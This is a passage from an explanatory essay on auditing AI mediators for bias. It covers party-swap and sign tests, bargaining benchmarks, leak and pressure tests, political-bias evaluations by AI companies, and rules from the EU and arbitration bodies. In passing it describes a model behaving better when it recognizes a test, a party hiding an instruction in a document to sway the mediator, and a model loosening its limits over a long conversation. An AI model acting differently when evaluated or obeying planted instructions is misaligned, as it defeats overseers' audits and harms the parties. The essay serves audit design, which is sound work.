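*z* = (40 − 30) / 3.87 ≈ 2.6, which gives *p* ≈ .01

This is a sign test. A fair mediator would produce a split at least this uneven only about once in a hundred audits. (An exact calculation gives .013.)

The auditor should report the size of the bias as well as the p-value, which doesn't measure it. Over all 400 runs, the mediator favored the first speaker 140 + 2 × 40 = 220 times, or 55 percent, so speaking first raises a party's chance of being favored from 45 to 55 percent. The auditor should also report the average effect in money.

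The sign test can also miss serious problems. In Suttle and Lillis's trials, GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning changed its verdict 58 percent of the time when the order was reversed, but the first party won 51 percent of the time. A sign test would find almost no lean, even though the outcome was close to random. An audit should therefore report how many results changed as well as how the changes split.

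A small audit that finds no significant bias is weak evidence of neutrality. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini mostly preferred the answer it saw first on 17 of 29 questions (59 percent), which is not statistically significant (p = .458). The same percentage of 290 questions would be significant (p ≈ .003).

The opposite mistake is to run many tests and report whichever one looks bad. At the usual 5% threshold, twenty tests of a perfectly fair mediator will produce one false alarm on average. Basu and Chakraborty ran 330 tests and corrected for this. An auditor should also correct for the number of tests, or decide in advance which few comparisons count.

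It is safer to score the messages that disputants would receive than the probabilities a model gives to possible first words, such as "A" or "B". Some testing tools use only those probabilities and don't let the model write a reply. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) found that this shortcut moved the measured order bias by 42 percentage points and overstated it in every condition tested. Some models often begin a reply with something other than a verdict, and forcing a verdict from them tends to return whichever answer was presented first.

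### Why passing is not enough

A mediator that always proposes an even split passes every party-swap test, because each party still gets half after the swap. The mediator who pressed every tenant to do what the law required also passes. The test detects only differences in treatment that depend on what the auditor swapped.

One remedy is to compare the mediator's proposals with a standard for a reasonable deal. In the contractor and client's dispute, going to court is worth 36 points to the contractor and 56 to the client. A mediator that proposes an even split, worth 50 to each, passes the swap test but still fails at its job, because the client would do better in court.

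Bargaining theory offers several standards. The Nash solution, named after the mathematician John Nash, picks the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains over their alternatives. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained without leaving the other worse off than in court. A third approach simply makes the gains equal. All three leave the review up in this dispute, but they disagree about the payment:

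| Standard | Share of the bill the client pays | Contractor's gain | Client's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gains | 80% | 20 | 20 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 87% | 25 | 18 |
| Nash | 99% | 33 | 14 |

On a bill of 10,000, the standards give settlements from 8,000 to about 9,900, so an auditor can't use them to identify one correct settlement. The auditor can still use them to detect a mediator whose proposals regularly fall outside that range or are always at the end that favors sellers. The calculation also requires the parties' true priorities and alternatives, which the auditor knows only in invented disputes.

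Likely court outcomes are another benchmark. The auditor can take decided cases, hide the verdicts, and check whether the mediator overestimates claimants' chances as often as respondents'. The cases should be recent or unpublished, because the model's training data may include older published verdicts. This test is most useful for evaluative mediators. It doesn't cover bargains that no court would order, such as letting a tenant paint her walls blue, and it counts the courts' biases as correct.

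In a pressure test, one party repeats a rejected demand, cites an authority or hides an instruction in a document, and the auditor measures how far the mediator's proposal moves. Suppose the contractor's insistence raises the proposed payment from 8,000 to 8,600, and the client's lowers it to 7,400. This mediator treats the parties identically, so it passes the swap test, but it rewards whoever is more stubborn. The auditor also needs runs in which a party produces new evidence, because otherwise a mediator that ignores everything would get a perfect score. Pressure tests cover only the tactics that the auditor thinks of.

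To test whether the mediator leaks what a party tells it in private, the auditor can run 100 pairs of mediations that are identical except that the contractor privately gives a limit of 4,000 in one and 7,000 in the other. A reader then sees only the messages the mediator sent the client before the first proposal, and guesses which mediation is which. The test leaves out the proposal and everything after it because a useful proposal has to reflect what the parties said in private. Someone guessing blindly would get about 50 pairs right. If the reader gets 65 right, the mediator is almost certainly leaking, since luck would produce a result that far from 50 less than once in 250 tries. Even if the reader does no better than chance, the mediator may still be leaking, since a frequent user could learn to spot subtler hints.

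Monitoring real results by group can catch problems that invented disputes don't contain, such as minority claimants recovering less of what they ask for, as they did in Albuquerque. But it takes many cases. If the share that claimants recover typically varies by 35 percentage points around the average, detecting a 5-point gap between two groups takes about 770 cases in each. The record must include impasses, or a mediator that drives one group out of the talks could look fair. Monitoring also can't separate the mediator's bias from differences in the cases each group brings or in how the other side treats each group.

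A model can score well on one of these tests for a bad reason. GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning was the configuration least swayed by better advocates, but Suttle and Lillis suggest that it may simply have been unable to tell strong arguments from weak ones.

### Borrowing from tests of political bias

Some AI companies already run a related audit on political questions. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair asks for the same kind of help from opposing political sides, such as an essay defending the Democrats' healthcare policies and one defending the Republicans'. A model then grades the answers on whether they engage equally well with both requests, whether they acknowledge other views and whether they refuse to help.

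| Model | Even-handedness score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, including its own. Anthropic checked some of the results with GPT-5, which agreed with Claude about even-handedness in 92 percent of cases. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85 percent of the time. But agreement between models doesn't prove they are right. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two models disagreed most about Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one answer sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked.

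Anthropic reports in its system card that Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3 percent through developer access, compared with 94.9 percent for Mythos 5. It reports results for its consumer app separately, which is good practice for a mediation service too.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) takes a different approach. It has about 500 questions, covering 100 topics from five political slants that range from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A model grades each answer for five faults:

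- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than the other
- refusing to answer without a good reason

OpenAI found little bias on neutral questions and moderate bias on charged ones. Charged liberal questions had the strongest effect. This matters because many messages in mediation are charged. An auditor could adapt all five faults to mediation with small changes. For instance, "amplifying the user's slant" would become "encouraging a party's anger in caucus".

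OpenAI also applied the grader to real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01 percent of responses showed signs of political bias. Most people aren't asking about politics, so the figure is weak evidence of how the model handles those who are. A mediation service could get a similarly small figure by counting biased messages as a share of all messages, so it should instead count the disputes that contain at least one.

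Both tests would need substantial changes before they could certify a mediator. Anthropic's test grades a single reply to a short prompt, whereas mediation can take hours. When studying harmful requests, Anthropic's reviewers noticed that Mythos 5.1 sometimes loosened a limit it had already set as a conversation went on. A mediator that gradually became less strict about confidentiality would have the same weakness.

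The political tests also measure whether two users get equally good help in separate conversations. A mediator deals with both parties in the same dispute, often with unequal evidence, and sometimes should treat their claims differently. If only the client has a bank record, giving both accounts equal support would be false balance. The auditor therefore has to swap the parties while keeping the evidence with the case it supports, and measure the settlement terms as well as the wording.

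The format of the test can also change the result. Radharapu and colleagues found that GPT-4o often picked a side unless the prompt explicitly offered a neutral option, and that models became extremely neutral when judging one-word positions. A mediator could therefore look impartial on short test cases but take sides when the parties make full arguments.

### Testing the service people actually use

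Confidentiality makes it hard to audit real mediations, but an auditor doesn't always need to read them. Just before the mediator makes a proposal, the service could, with the parties' consent, give a second copy of the mediator the same case with the parties' names or order swapped. The service would tell the auditor only how much the proposal changed, so nobody outside the service would see what the parties said. The auditor would still need to verify that the service ran the check honestly, perhaps by planting invented disputes among the real ones.

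Updates can make an audit out of date. The American Arbitration Association's *Release Notes* for version 1.6 of an arbitration tool list changes to intake, AI-assisted review and several other parts of the service. Any of these could affect how the tool treats the parties, even if the underlying model is the same. A service should rerun the swap test before each release, using disputes its developers haven't seen, because they may tune the system to cases they have seen.

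The auditor also has to test the finished product, including its instructions and its software for handling caucuses, because a model's sycophancy can differ widely between a consumer app and developer access.

A model may also behave better when it recognizes a test. Two disputes that differ only in an ethnic name are an obvious clue, so the auditor should run them in separate conversations and vary irrelevant details. Test cases based on real files, used with permission, are harder to recognize than invented ones. The best check is to compare test results with live ones. If a mediator's proposals barely change in the audit but change substantially in the confidential reruns, the audit is measuring how the model behaves when it is being tested.

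### Who could require an audit

The Model Standards were written for human mediators, and they require impartiality but set no test for it. A person who uses a language model to help with a mediation still has the same duties. It is less clear who has those duties when the model works alone.

The American Arbitration Association, a large American provider of arbitration and mediation, asks organizations in its *AAAi Standards for AI in ADR* to design AI that supports fair and unbiased outcomes. It also reminds arbitrators and mediators that their existing ethical obligations still apply. This guidance is sensible, but a service could claim to meet it without publishing any measurements.

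The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, a tool for arbitration rather than mediation, handles two-party commercial and construction cases based on documents alone, if both parties agree to use it. The software summarizes each party's claims and evidence, and the parties check the summaries. It then analyzes the main issues and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews, revises if necessary and issues. According to Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026), the association trained the tool on more than 1,500 construction awards. If past arbitrators favored one kind of party, the tool could have learned to do the same.

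Quinn Emanuel, a law firm, noted that the tool had not yet issued an award as of March 2026, partly because both sides must agree to use it. But its role may grow. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports that the association is also promoting AI that drafts proposed settlements, which is much closer to mediation.

The human arbitrator is the main safeguard, but people often stay close to a draft they are given. The parties can't check for this, because they never see the tool's analysis of the issues or its draft award. An auditor could compare drafts with final awards over many cases. If arbitrators rarely change the result, the auditor needs to run the swap test on the drafts. The American Arbitration Association says it evaluates the tool's reliability and looks for potential bias. Parties deciding whether to use the tool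 would want to know which swaps the association tried and how often the result changed.

Outsiders may be able to run a rough audit. In March 2026, the American Arbitration Association (2026) launched a Resolution Simulator that gives one party a simulated decision using the same reasoning as the AI Arbitrator. A law firm could submit the same construction dispute twice with the parties' names swapped. This would test the simulated decision but not the human review that follows in a real case.

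Courts can step in afterward. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* describes a Canadian decision that set aside an arbitrator's award for relying too heavily on AI, and raises the question of how anyone could detect such reliance when the award contains no obvious errors. A losing party will rarely have the evidence, so it makes sense to collect it before any dispute arises.

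The EU's AI Act treats some dispute-resolution software as high-risk, including AI that helps judges interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case, and AI with a similar role in alternative dispute resolution when the outcome has legal effects for the parties. A tool that drafts arbitration awards fits this description well. An AI mediator is harder to classify because it imposes no outcome, yet a signed settlement is usually a binding contract. A model that predicts how a court would rule seems more likely to count as high-risk than one used only to relay messages and pose questions.

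Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, examine their data for bias, keep logs and allow human oversight. For this category, the provider normally assesses its own compliance, and the Act does not prescribe a party-swap test. The duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2, 2027 at the latest for this kind of system. A provider should therefore check which date is in force.

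The International Council for Online Dispute Resolution has voluntary standards under which services should treat parties impartially, including when they use algorithms, and have systems that outsiders can audit. A service that ignores these standards may lose some credibility but faces no penalty.

The organizations that send disputes to a mediator could act sooner than regulators. A court or an online marketplace could refuse to use a service unless an independent auditor repeats the swap, pressure and leak tests on every major version and publishes the results. The marketplace shouldn't choose the auditor alone, since it may have a stake of its own.
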